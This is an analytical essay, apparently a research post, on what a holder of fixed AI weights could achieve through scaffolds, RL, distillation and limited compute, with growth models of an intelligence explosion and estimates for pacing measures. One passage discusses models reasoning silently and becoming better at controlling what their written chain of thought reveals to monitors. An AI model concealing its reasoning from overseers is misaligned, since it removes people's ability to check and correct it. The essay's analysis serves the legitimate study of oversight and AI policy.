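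Progress outside pretraining has been substantial too. Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, compared open reasoning models whose base models had the same perplexity. Later models scored higher on Epoch AI's index of general capability, improving about half as fast as the best open models overall (range 35 to 75 per cent). On this estimate, a holder who kept up with everyone else's post-training but never got a better base model would fall behind the best open models at about half the rate at which those models improve.

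That is probably too hopeful. A newer model with the same perplexity as an old one may still have been pretrained on text with far more worked reasoning, and its developer had the compute for a modern RL programme. Ivanov also doubts that the figure applies to closed frontier models, or would hold if developers could improve models only by post-training. Even so, the figure is hard to reconcile with the strongest version of Pachocki's view, that a base model's perplexity largely determines what anyone can do with it.

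One ability that does seem to depend closely on pretraining is solving a problem without writing out the steps. In a 2026 OpenAI study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues found that models do this better when their base model has lower perplexity, and that some architecture changes also help. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects more evidence of the correlation with perplexity.

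Architecture would matter because a token passes through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many sequential reasoning steps the model can perform before it has to produce something. Writing down an intermediate result gives the model another pass through all the layers. A looped Transformer gets around the limit by sending each token through the same layers several times, and draganover cites a report that GPT-6 Astra works this way. K2.5's 61 layers are fixed, so its holder can get more reasoning only by letting it write more.

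Wang, Low and colleagues studied silent reasoning because it affects oversight. People who monitor AI agents rely partly on the agents' written reasoning, and a model that needs to write less gives them less to read. RL and training on model-generated data could instead make models better at controlling what their written reasoning shows. The researchers call both measures imperfect proxies for how easy a model is to monitor. If the pattern holds, an old base model improved by further RL will keep doing its harder thinking in writing, but that writing may become a less reliable guide to what the model is doing.

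## Growth models of AI improving AI, with and without retraining

Without a new pretraining run, a model can still work on its own scaffold, notes and adapters, and the improved system can then look for further improvements. Simple growth models show the conditions under which this loop levels off or accelerates, but they can't predict which will happen because nobody has measured the most important quantities well.

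### A loop that levels off

Suppose a model's first round of work on itself makes it 22 per cent more productive. On a logarithmic scale that is a gain of 0.2, because e^0.2 is about 1.22, and on this scale the gains from successive rounds simply add up. If each round's gain is a fraction q of the one before, and q is below 1, the total is

0.2 + 0.2q + 0.2q² + … = 0.2 / (1 − q)

With q = 0.7 the total is 0.67, so the model's productivity can never exceed e^0.67, or about 1.95 times its starting level. Ten rounds bring it to 1.91 times. These numbers are only an illustration, and the limit depends heavily on q. It is 7.4 times at q = 0.9 and 55 times at q = 0.95, and at q = 1 there is no limit.

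The value of q depends on how quickly the easy improvements run out and on whether an improved system is better at finding more. Suppose a system that got no better at finding improvements would gain 70 per cent as much in each round as in the last. If each round also makes the system 20 per cent better at finding them, q rises to 0.84 and the limit to about 3.5 times. To keep the gains from shrinking, each round would have to make the system 43 per cent better at finding improvements, but the first round made it only 22 per cent more productive. The ignition test on AIDE², which was meant to detect this kind of effect, was inconclusive. Faster rounds would bring the system to its limit sooner without raising the limit.

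### Returns to research

In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) consider what would happen if AI systems did all AI research on a fixed amount of hardware. In their simplest example, one AI researcher writes a paper a month, and the first two papers double the efficiency of the software, so the same hardware can run two researchers. The pace of progress after that depends on how many papers each further doubling takes.

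| Doubling | Researchers | Papers needed if progress fizzles | Months | Papers needed if progress explodes | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

If each doubling requires twice as many papers as the last, every doubling takes the same time. If it requires three times as many, progress slows down. If it requires only one and a half times as many, progress speeds up so much that the example reaches infinite efficiency after eight months, which could not happen in reality.

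Eth and Davidson define the returns to research, r, as the number of times software doubles when the total research ever done doubles. They count any improvement as a doubling if it helps research as much as running twice as many copies of the AI would. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. Suppose the first doubling takes a month. With r = 3, the next three take 19, 12 and 7.6 days. With r = 0.7, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, but the five doublings together still make the software about 30 times better in less than a year. By Eth and Davidson's very rough comparison, this is similar to the current pace of progress from software and hardware together, so AI could improve a great deal even if each doubling takes longer than the last.

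*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), a follow-up from Forethought, sets this out as a semi-endogenous growth model, which economists use to explain why steady progress takes ever more researchers. Leaving out some scaling constants, the equations are

dS/dt = a × R^λ × S^(1 − β)

R = L^α × C^(1 − α)

S is the level of software and R is the research effort, which combines thinking (L) with compute for experiments (C). The exponent α sets how much thinking matters relative to compute. λ is below 1 because researchers working in parallel get in each other's way, and β sets how quickly improvements become harder to find. Once AI does all the research, L grows in proportion to S while C stays fixed. The growth rate of software is then proportional to S^(λα − β), so progress accelerates if r = λα / β is greater than 1.

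The paper's median values are α = 0.5, λ = 0.6 and β = 0.25, which give r = 1.2. Each doubling then takes only about 3 per cent less time than the one before. At that rate, progress would be twice as fast after 20 doublings, which amount to a millionfold improvement.

The median comes from a long series of adjustments to the result of an image recognition study, in which training efficiency doubled 1.4 times for each doubling of research effort. The paper raises this to 4, because more efficient training also produces smarter models and because post-training adds further gains. It then lowers the figure to 1.2, mainly because compute would no longer grow and the easiest improvements would already have been made. The plausible range is 0.4 to 3.6.

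None of this measures r for work on one fixed model, because the chain starts from training efficiency. The paper also warns that post-training may have steeply diminishing returns if the base model stays the same.

### How much retraining slows the loop

A company that can retrain still has to wait for each training run. In Forethought's note on this delay, a rough piece of research from March 2025, Tom Davidson assumes that software must double about five times before the pace of software progress doubles. (That corresponds to an r of about 2.5, so it describes a case where acceleration is fairly strong.)

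To double the overall pace, the company must also retrain twice as fast. It can do this by using one doubling of training efficiency to train an equally good model in half the time, instead of a better model in the same time. The pace therefore doubles after six software doublings instead of five. If the first doubling takes a month, the growth model without retraining reaches infinity after 7.7 months and the one with retraining after 9.2 months, about 20 per cent later. In a much more explosive case, where one software doubling is enough to double the pace without retraining, retraining raises the requirement to two doublings and makes the time to infinity about 70 per cent longer.

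Eth and Davidson use a geometric series to show why repeated training runs need not stop the loop. If the first run takes two months and each later one takes 90 per cent as long as the last, any number of runs fits into 20 months. If each takes 75 per cent as long, they fit into eight months. This works only if the company can keep shortening its runs while r stays above 1 and can spread each run over enough chips.

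*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* simulates AI progress with many combinations of parameters. Retraining barely changes the chance of fitting at least three years of AI progress into one year, which is 57 per cent with retraining and 56 per cent without. In the simulations, retraining also reduces the slowdown, because a company whose progress is slowing can use longer training runs.

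### Five months or sixteen

Davidson's spreadsheet models give a much larger delay. They begin with an AI system that can do all AI research and took 100 days and 10^29 operations to train. The company then uses the training hardware to improve the system. In the version with retraining, it uses half the hardware to search for better algorithms and the other half to keep training the AI, building on the original run. In the version without retraining, it uses all the hardware for research, and every discovery immediately makes the AI more productive.

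| Software doublings needed to double the pace | Months to infinity, without retraining | With retraining, after a 100-day first run | With retraining, after a 30-day first run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 2 | 3 | 10 | – |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

With a 100-day first run, retraining makes the process take about three times as long, because at first even much better algorithms add little to a total that took 100 days to build up. After 60 days, the AI's effective training compute has risen only from 1 × 10^29 to 1.6 × 10^29 operations. With a 30-day first run, the process takes about twice as long. The earlier calculation gave a delay of only 20 per cent because it assumed that training runs had already become shorter as progress sped up. If a company automated its research suddenly, while its training runs were still long, its delay would be closer to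 the spreadsheet's. Part of the gap between the spreadsheets comes from the version with retraining having only half as much hardware for research.

The spreadsheet behind the five-month figure assumes that every useful discovery improves the existing AI immediately and that such discoveries never run out. Davidson considers the first assumption appropriate for better prompts, tools and quantisation, and perhaps for fine-tuning. He also thinks that large gains of this kind could allow very rapid progress without retraining from scratch. But the spreadsheet lets those gains continue without limit, so the five-month figure doesn't describe the situation of someone who can't retrain.

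### Adding a ceiling

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* includes a ceiling for software in general. Each time software doubles, r falls by the same amount, until it reaches zero at the ceiling. The paper puts this ceiling 6 to 16 orders of magnitude above the first AI that can fully automate AI research, but the estimate assumes companies can retrain. The ceiling for a fixed set of weights must be lower, and nobody knows where it is.

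The table applies the same rule to two invented ceilings. It starts with r = 1.5 and a first doubling of one month, and ignores any loss from researchers getting in each other's way. Each doubling then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. Without a ceiling, these settings come close to Davidson's five-month case.

| Productivity compared with the start | Months, no ceiling | Months, ceiling at 1,024 times | Months, ceiling at 32 times |
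|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 16 times | 2.9 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 32 times | 3.3 | 3.6 | 4.5 |
| 256 times | 4.1 | 6.2 | Never |
| 1,024 times | 4.4 | 24 | Never |
| Infinite | 4.8 | Never | Never |

The three cases look almost the same up to a 16-fold gain, so a loop that speeds up in its first few months provides little evidence about where it will stop. With the higher ceiling, the system takes about six months to improve 256-fold, then another 17 months to improve by the final factor of four.

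The holder of fixed weights could also lead at first and fall behind later. In Davidson's 16-month case, the company that retrains is at least 13 times as productive after 200 days and still accelerating. It would pass the 32-fold mark by the ninth month and keep going, while a holder with the lower ceiling would have stopped improving at 32-fold in the fifth. Both schedules are far too fast for most holders. Performing 10^29 operations in 100 days would take about 15 million B200s running at 35 per cent of their 16-bit peak.

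OpenAI apparently reused the GPT-4o base for o3, which suggests that the ceiling can be well above a model's capability at first release. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives capability scores of 127 for GPT-4o and 149 for o3, although the two had roughly the same pretraining loss. Much of that gain came from RL, so it is weak evidence of how much better scaffolds and notes could improve a model.

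### Can more thinking replace experiments?

These models assume that more thinking can partly make up for a shortage of experiments. With α = 0.5, a thousand times as much thinking and the same compute give about 32 times as much research effort (1000^0.5). Sceptics of a software explosion doubt this, because testing new ideas takes compute.

The key quantity is the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily thinking and compute can replace each other. If σ is above 1, they are substitutes, and a shortage of compute need not stop progress. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and fixed compute limits how much research effort any amount of thinking can produce. Software progress would then explode only if improvements became easier to find as algorithms got better. But if that were true, human researchers could also cause an explosion without AI, which seems unlikely.

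Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. As compute became cheaper relative to researchers' wages, the companies used much more of it per employee. This suggests that compute and researchers are substitutes, with σ about 2.58. If both inputs start with equal weight, a thousand times as much thinking would then give about 330 times as much research effort.

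But researchers may need experiments nearly as large as the newest models. Those models grew so fast that the cost of each such experiment rose faster than wages, even as compute got cheaper. When Whitfill and Wu allowed for this, their estimate of σ fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra thinking adds nothing unless the number of large experiments grows with it.

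Both estimates rest on weak data. Whitfill and Wu's only figure for research compute came from OpenAI, which in 2024 spent a third as much on it as on training compute. They applied that ratio to every company and year, which amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed. They acknowledge that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate is sensitive to how the price of compute is calculated. A different method lowered it to 0.89, just inside the range for complements rather than substitutes, although Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar.

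Eth and Davidson offer several replies to the compute objection. More efficient algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, and AI systems with plenty of time to think could design experiments better, catch bugs before running them and stop them as soon as the answer is clear. They could also rely on small experiments, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from runs with less than a thousandth of the compute. Small experiments would work badly for discoveries like the Transformer, whose advantage grows with scale. Human researchers interviewed for the *AI 2027* forecast estimated that having a tenth of the compute would slow their progress by only 40 per cent, but they had not tried it.

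In Whitfill and Wu's second model, efficiency gains let each experiment use less compute, but the company also uses those gains to train a more advanced AI model, so large experiments remain just as scarce. This doesn't apply to someone who keeps the weights fixed. If the AI model stays the same size and agents make it run twice as fast, the same hardware can test twice as many scaffolds on it.

After allowing for the shortage of compute, Eth and Davidson lower their best guess for r from between 1 and 4 to between 0.5 and 2. They expect it to be near the top of that range if prompting and scaffolding can produce large gains, because such work needs few large experiments. The compute objection is therefore weakest for improvements that leave the weights fixed, where the bigger worry is a limit on the total gains.

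### Progress at a company that retrains

Anthropic can use every kind of improvement, including retraining, so its recent progress gives some idea of how strong the feedback is with retraining. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

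METR found that the models' scores on a combined index of capability tests had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from other developers gave 1.4. Most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so the speed-up may be smaller for messier work.

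*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the current acceleration. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of it, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a forecast from the AI Futures Project, converts this into a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI (on a logarithmic scale, 80 per cent of a doubling is 2^0.8, or about 1.74). Lifland and colleagues now think that AI able to replace a company's entire research staff will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down.

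Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR adds that researchers on both sides were very unsure how to interpret much of it. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

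A doubled pace is possible with r above or below 1. A new tool can make researchers faster once, and progress can then continue at the higher speed or slow as ideas run out. For r to be above 1, each improvement would have to shorten the wait for the next, and showing that would take several such measurements over time. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Its figures combine new pretraining runs with everything Anthropic does afterwards, so they don't show how much of the speed-up would remain without retraining.

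### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model. The delay is for at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei called the delay very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage.

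Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that, according to the AI Futures Project's model, putting off Anthropic's training run by 42 days would delay the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, or about 6 per cent of the postponement. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. Anthropic's other research would continue in the meantime.

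The same group has estimated the effect of other ways to slow AI progress. Amodei also proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new frontier model to improve later ones, and Anthropic will try a 14-day version. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how long these waiting periods would delay superintelligence. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) looked at limiting the share of a company's compute that goes into making models more capable.

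| Measure | Estimated delay | Delay to what |
|---|---|---|
| Putting off one pretraining run by six weeks | 2 to 3 days | Dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait before using each new model for research | 37 days | Superintelligence |
| 60-day wait before using each new model for research | 126 days | Superintelligence |
| 15 per cent cap on compute for capabilities research | About a year | Intelligence explosion |

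The rows are only roughly comparable because their end points differ, and all the estimates come from one group's modelling, but the differences are large. A waiting period delays progress by more than its own length because it applies again with every new model. Gould and Bostock explain that the effect is still limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The cap on compute has by far the largest effect, which suggests that these forecasters think experiments limit progress much more than the date of any one pretraining run does.

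A limit on pretraining also doesn't restrict other kinds of progress. Jakub Pachocki, who proposed limits based partly on perplexity, lists this among the idea's weaknesses, as Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) note in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*.

Anthropic can put whatever its researchers discover in November and December into the January run. A holder that lost the ability to pretrain couldn't do this, so its setback could be larger than the estimated 2 to 3 days.

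## What limited compute allows a holder of weights

Anthropic can put off a pretraining run and still have the chips to do it later. Someone who holds a strong model's weights but has far fewer chips must choose between running the model, experimenting with it and training it.

### Three budgets

The three holders considered here have 32 B200 chips (four servers of eight), 1,000 and 20,000. Even the largest has little compute compared with the leading laboratories. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used the equivalent of 1.74 million H100 chips, Google DeepMind 1.58 million and Anthropic 1.19 million. A B200 has about 2.3 times the peak 8-bit arithmetic speed of an H100, so 20,000 B200s would have been 2.6 per cent of OpenAI's compute and 3.9 per cent of Anthropic's. Spending on compute has since been growing about threefold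 a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, so 20,000 B200s are now probably about 1 per cent of what either company uses.

The table shows what each holder could do if it used all its chips for one thing.

| | 32 B200s | 1,000 B200s | 20,000 B200s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost at $2 per chip-hour | $560,000 | $18 million | $350 million |
| Copies of K2.5 working as agents | 500 | 16,000 | 320,000 |
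| Hard problems per day with TTT-Discover's method | 3 | 80 | 1,700 |
| Cursor's training of Composer 2 | 23 years | 9 months | 13 days |
| K2's pretraining | 4 years | 6 weeks | 2 days |
| A run as large as Grok 4's | 600 years | 20 years | 1 year |

The training times assume that the chips reach 35 per cent of their 16-bit peak, but a newcomer may do much worse. Arcee AI, an American start-up, trained an open model called Trinity Large on 2,048 Nvidia B300 chips. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes the model as a mixture of experts that uses 13 billion of its 400 billion weights per token and was trained on 17 trillion tokens. Training it therefore took 1.3 × 10^24 operations. Pretraining lasted 33 days, according to VentureBeat, so the chips averaged only about a tenth of their peak. At that rate, every training time in the table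 would be three and a half times as long.

A holder with four servers can do everything in tier one, including rewriting scaffolds, building up notes and running hundreds of agents for weeks. It can also do most of tier two, but only with adapters, because training all of K2.5's weights takes the memory of at least 67 B200s. It can't do heavy RL on K2.5 or pretrain anything but a tiny model. Trinity Nano, Arcee's smallest model, uses 1 billion weights per token and was trained on 10 trillion tokens. Repeating that training on four servers would take four weeks at the table's speed and over three months at Arcee's. With a larger model, the holder could also run fewer agents. Each copy of K3 needs two servers, so the holder could run only two copies.

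With 1,000 chips, a holder can update all of K2.5's weights and attempt a serious RL programme. Composer 2's training would take nine months by the optimistic estimate, but could take nearly six years if all the work were RL. Even after nine months, anyone might be able to download a model as good at hacking as the stolen one was when training began. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that open models trail closed ones by six to seven months in hacking ability.

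The same holder could pretrain a respectable model such as Arcee's Trinity Large in just under ten weeks. The Decoder reports that the Trinity Large project cost roughly $20 million, about half the venture capital Arcee had raised. The French company Mistral trained Large 4, which has a trillion weights, on 4,000 chips in about two months, according to Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*. By Mistral's own figures, Large 4 solved 62 per cent of a set of long software tasks, one point more than the best rival in its comparison. Three more weeks of training then raised its coding and cyber-defence scores, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*. But the pretraining would take eight months on 1,000 chips, and somebody who already holds frontier weights has little reason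 to spend that long on a model that only matches the best free downloads.

The holder with 20,000 chips can use all four tiers, as long as it doesn't try to match the frontier in size. Repeating Composer 2's training would take it between two weeks and three and a half months. A run like Grok 4's, which Epoch AI lists as the largest known at about 5 × 10^26 operations, would occupy every chip for a year. Frontier training compute has been growing about fivefold a year, so the newest runs are probably larger.

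These budgets can grow. Epoch AI points out that much of the world's AI compute lies outside the top laboratories, and a company using an open model could rent some of it for a few months. A thief who did the same would risk the chips' owner noticing.

### Agents, experiments and training on the same chips

Agents that do AI research need chips for their experiments as well as chips to run on. If the holder with 1,000 chips uses half of them to run 8,000 agents, the agents share the other 500 for experiments, and each gets an hour and a half on one chip per day. Even a small experiment such as a PostTrainBench run takes ten hours on one chip, so each agent could do one only about once a week. If every agent had its own chip for experiments, the holder could run only about 940 agents, which would take 59 chips.

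These ratios are the same for 32 chips and for 20,000, but a bigger budget allows larger experiments. A holder with few chips would therefore do best to work on scaffolds, kernels and notes.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that the final runs behind released models took 9.6 per cent of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024, compared with 22.6 per cent for MiniMax and 12.3 per cent for Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers. The rest of the spending went to experiments, synthetic data, and models that the companies never released. A follower should be able to skip some of this work by learning from the leaders what works, which would raise the share spent on final runs. MiniMax's share fits that idea, but Z.ai's doesn't, and three companies are too few to settle it.

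If the holder with 20,000 chips gave a tenth of them to training, as OpenAI did with its research budget, Composer 2's programme would take at least four months instead of 13 days. But a private holder has no customers to serve. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute and $2.7 billion on running its models for customers. In 2025 OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and serving users, so a holder with 1 per cent of OpenAI's total compute could have about 2 per cent of OpenAI's research compute.

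The balance also shifts over time, because the capacity to run agents is growing faster than the capacity to train models. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the capacity of AI chips to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while their 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Some of the difference comes from newer hardware, so someone with the same chips as last year benefits only from the software improvements.

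### The 27-year training run

If a laboratory trains its next model in 100 days, a holder with 1 per cent of the laboratory's compute would need 10,000 days, or a little over 27 years, to repeat the run.

This assumes that both give the run the same share of their chips, but a desperate holder could give more. If OpenAI still spends half its compute on research and a tenth of that on final runs, then a year's final runs use a twentieth of its compute for that year. A holder with 1 per cent of OpenAI's compute could match that in five years, but only by shutting down all its agents and experiments.

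Nobody sensible would start a 27-year run anyway, because someone who started later would finish sooner. Epoch AI estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 3 each year, and that hardware gives 1.35 times as much computing for the same money. Together, these make a training run about 4 times cheaper each year. A holder who waits t years before starting will finish after

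t + 27.4 / 4.05^t

years. The total is smallest, at 3.3 years, if the holder waits 2.6 years and then trains for 8.6 months. For any job too big to finish sooner, the best length for the run itself is always 1 / ln(4.05) years, or 8.6 months, which is why Epoch AI considers runs of more than about nine months a mistake.

A holder who can't replace its chips gains only from better algorithms. It has to find out what these are, and laboratories keep many of them secret. It should wait 3.1 years and then train for 11 months, finishing after four years. If frontier runs keep growing fivefold a year, they will by then be about 600 times larger than the run the holder set out to copy.

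Training a smaller model is quicker. DeepMind's rule that training text should grow in proportion to model size implies that a run with a hundredth of the compute should use a tenth as many weights and a tenth as much text. That run would take the holder 100 days, but each generation from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times as much compute as the one before, so the holder would end up roughly a generation behind. If the holder also had methods ten times as efficient, it could complete a run with a tenth of the laboratory's effective compute in the same 100 days.

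The holder's agents might speed up the search for more efficient methods. But a hundredfold gain in efficiency closes the gap only if the laboratory doesn't get it too, and the laboratory has a hundred times as many chips to search with.

### What the weights leave out

A report on securing model weights by RAND (2024), an American policy research organisation, describes the weights as the culmination of the compute, data and algorithms that go into training a model. To use the weights, a holder needs only the model's architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal, and enough compute to run the model. Reproducing the weights would require everything that went into making them.

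Someone who has only the weights lacks the training code, the data, the RL environments and the staff's knowledge. The improvements that take the least compute also depend least on these. Tier one needs none of them. An adapter needs some examples and a short training program, which are easy to make or find. Heavy RL needs thousands of tasks with reliable verifiers and a method that stays stable for months. A new pretraining run needs all four missing parts.

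Staff knowledge is the hardest part to picture from outside, and Arcee's report gives some examples. In the first attempts at Trinity Large, the part of the network that assigns tokens to experts became unstable, and the team had to devise a new way to balance the load among them. A rule for splitting long numbers into tokens sometimes took minutes on a single document. Some versions of the training software didn't fully support the new chips and later ones ran slowly on them, so the team tried versions until one worked. A laboratory's engineers know hundreds of such lessons, and almost none of them can be learned from the finished weights.

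In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee doubts that a thief would learn much about AI research from the weights. They show the architecture but little else, unless the developer trained the model on its own internal documents, in which case the thief could ask the model about them. Banerjee also thinks that anyone able to steal the weights has probably stolen many of the developer's secrets as well. If so, someone who has only the weights is more likely to have downloaded an open model than to have stolen one.

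The main counterargument is that a model good enough to do research can rebuild much of what is missing. Banerjee accepts that if a laboratory had an unreleased model that made its research five times as fast, a thief could use the model to speed up its own research by the same factor. In *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, Harjas (2026) goes further and argues that the theft of a superhuman automated researcher would wipe out America's lead. But a thief's shortage of compute for experiments would still limit the gain.

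People have rebuilt well-guarded discoveries before, often quickly. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the example of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Within seven months, a small academic team that knew only the outline of its design had built a similar system with perhaps half the training compute. The team's system scored 80 per cent on a standard measure, compared with AlphaFold 2's 90. Several companies also produced reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. In both cases, people had a better idea of where to look because they knew the result was possible, and someone who holds a working copy of a model knows at least that much.

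A holder today can also build on much public material. Arcee adapted an open training framework, an open version of the Muon optimiser and DeepSeek's published mixture-of-experts design. Its data supplier generated over 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text, mostly by having models rephrase good documents. K2.5 could generate that much in about seven months on 1,000 B200s, or 11 days on 20,000, and a smaller model would be much faster. Agents can already write a working training program from scratch, as they do on PostTrainBench, and can turn existing codebases into RL tasks.

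Getting a subtle method to work is harder. In Epoch AI's test of research ability, Claude Fable 5 couldn't match SDPO even when it had the paper. Newer models will probably do better, so the missing code, data and environments seem likely to delay a capable holder by months. Rebuilding them doesn't replace the large experiments from which the original developer learned what works at scale.

### Whether better methods favour the compute-poor

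Epoch AI's essay examines whether developers with a tenth of the frontier's compute can make up the difference by being more efficient. A method that helps everyone equally leaves the tenfold gap unchanged, so narrowing it requires methods that give developers with less compute a larger boost. The essay considers inventing better methods, copying other people's, and learning from stronger models.

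Epoch AI concludes that compute-rich developers probably have the advantage in invention, noting that modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from OpenAI and Google. Testing ideas takes compute, some of the best ideas bring greater gains in larger runs, and the richest laboratories can hire the most sought-after researchers. Scarcity may still encourage invention, because a small developer has good reason to try risky ideas that save compute, while a company about to start an enormous run may prefer a recipe it trusts.

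Large laboratories also copy small ones by reading their papers and studying their open models. A developer that learned a rival's training methods on the day of release would still need perhaps three months to train a model with them, and the rival would keep improving during that time. A copied scaffold or memory system needs no training run, so a holder of weights can use it the same afternoon.

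Learning from a stronger model is the only method that clearly helps developers with little compute more than those with a lot. Epoch AI guesses that it shrinks a tenfold compute gap severalfold without closing it. The evidence is thin, and the amount of compute saved varies enormously between tests.

### Distilling the held model

Distillation trains a small student model to imitate a larger teacher, often on text the teacher has written. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that American agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on a large scale. A company that holds the teacher's weights can generate as much text as its chips allow, without relying on a rival's service that could cut off access at any time.

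The weights also give the holder the teacher's full probabilities for every next token. The student can then learn by minimising

L = Σ p × ln(p / q)

where p is the teacher's probability for a token, q is the student's, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. Suppose the teacher gives one token 90 per cent and another 10 per cent, while the student gives each 50 per cent. Then L is 0.37, and it falls to zero as the student comes to agree. Ordinary text would show the student only which token came next, and nothing about how plausible the alternative was. The simplest version requires both models to use the same tokeniser.

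DeepSeek's distillation of its reasoning model R1 into several Qwen models shows how much a student can keep.

| Model | Active weights | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
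| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student kept most of the teacher's score on MATH but less than half of it on GPQA's hard science questions. The largest student saves little arithmetic per token, because R1 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion weights at a time. But the student needs much less memory than R1 and fits easily on one chip.

This took about 4 billion tokens of R1's output. Four B200 servers running K2.5 could generate as many in three and a half days. At the table's speed, the same servers could then train a 32-billion-weight student in under nine hours. Even the holder with the fewest chips could therefore use distillation, provided it can download a good small base model. It could use the student for the routine parts of research and save the teacher for the hard ones, much as AIDE² used a strong model to redesign agents that ran on a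 cheap one.

With 1,000 chips, a holder could go further and distil K2.5 into a new model that starts from random weights. K2.5 would process the whole pretraining text and supply its probabilities while the student trained. For a student with 4 billion active weights and as much text as K2 was trained on, this would take about three weeks, with nearly three-quarters of that time spent running K2.5. The holder could give the student a newer architecture, so the smaller model could use some discoveries that K2.5 can't.

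Epoch AI's estimate of the benefit doesn't carry over directly to this case. A company with little compute that distils a rival's model gains abilities its own models lacked, but a holder who distils its own best model gets only a model that takes less compute to run and keeps some of the original's abilities. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller kept the same broad range of abilities, and small distilled models tend to be weak at recalling facts. To surpass the teacher, the student would need RL on tasks of its own, which would draw on the same limited supply of chips.
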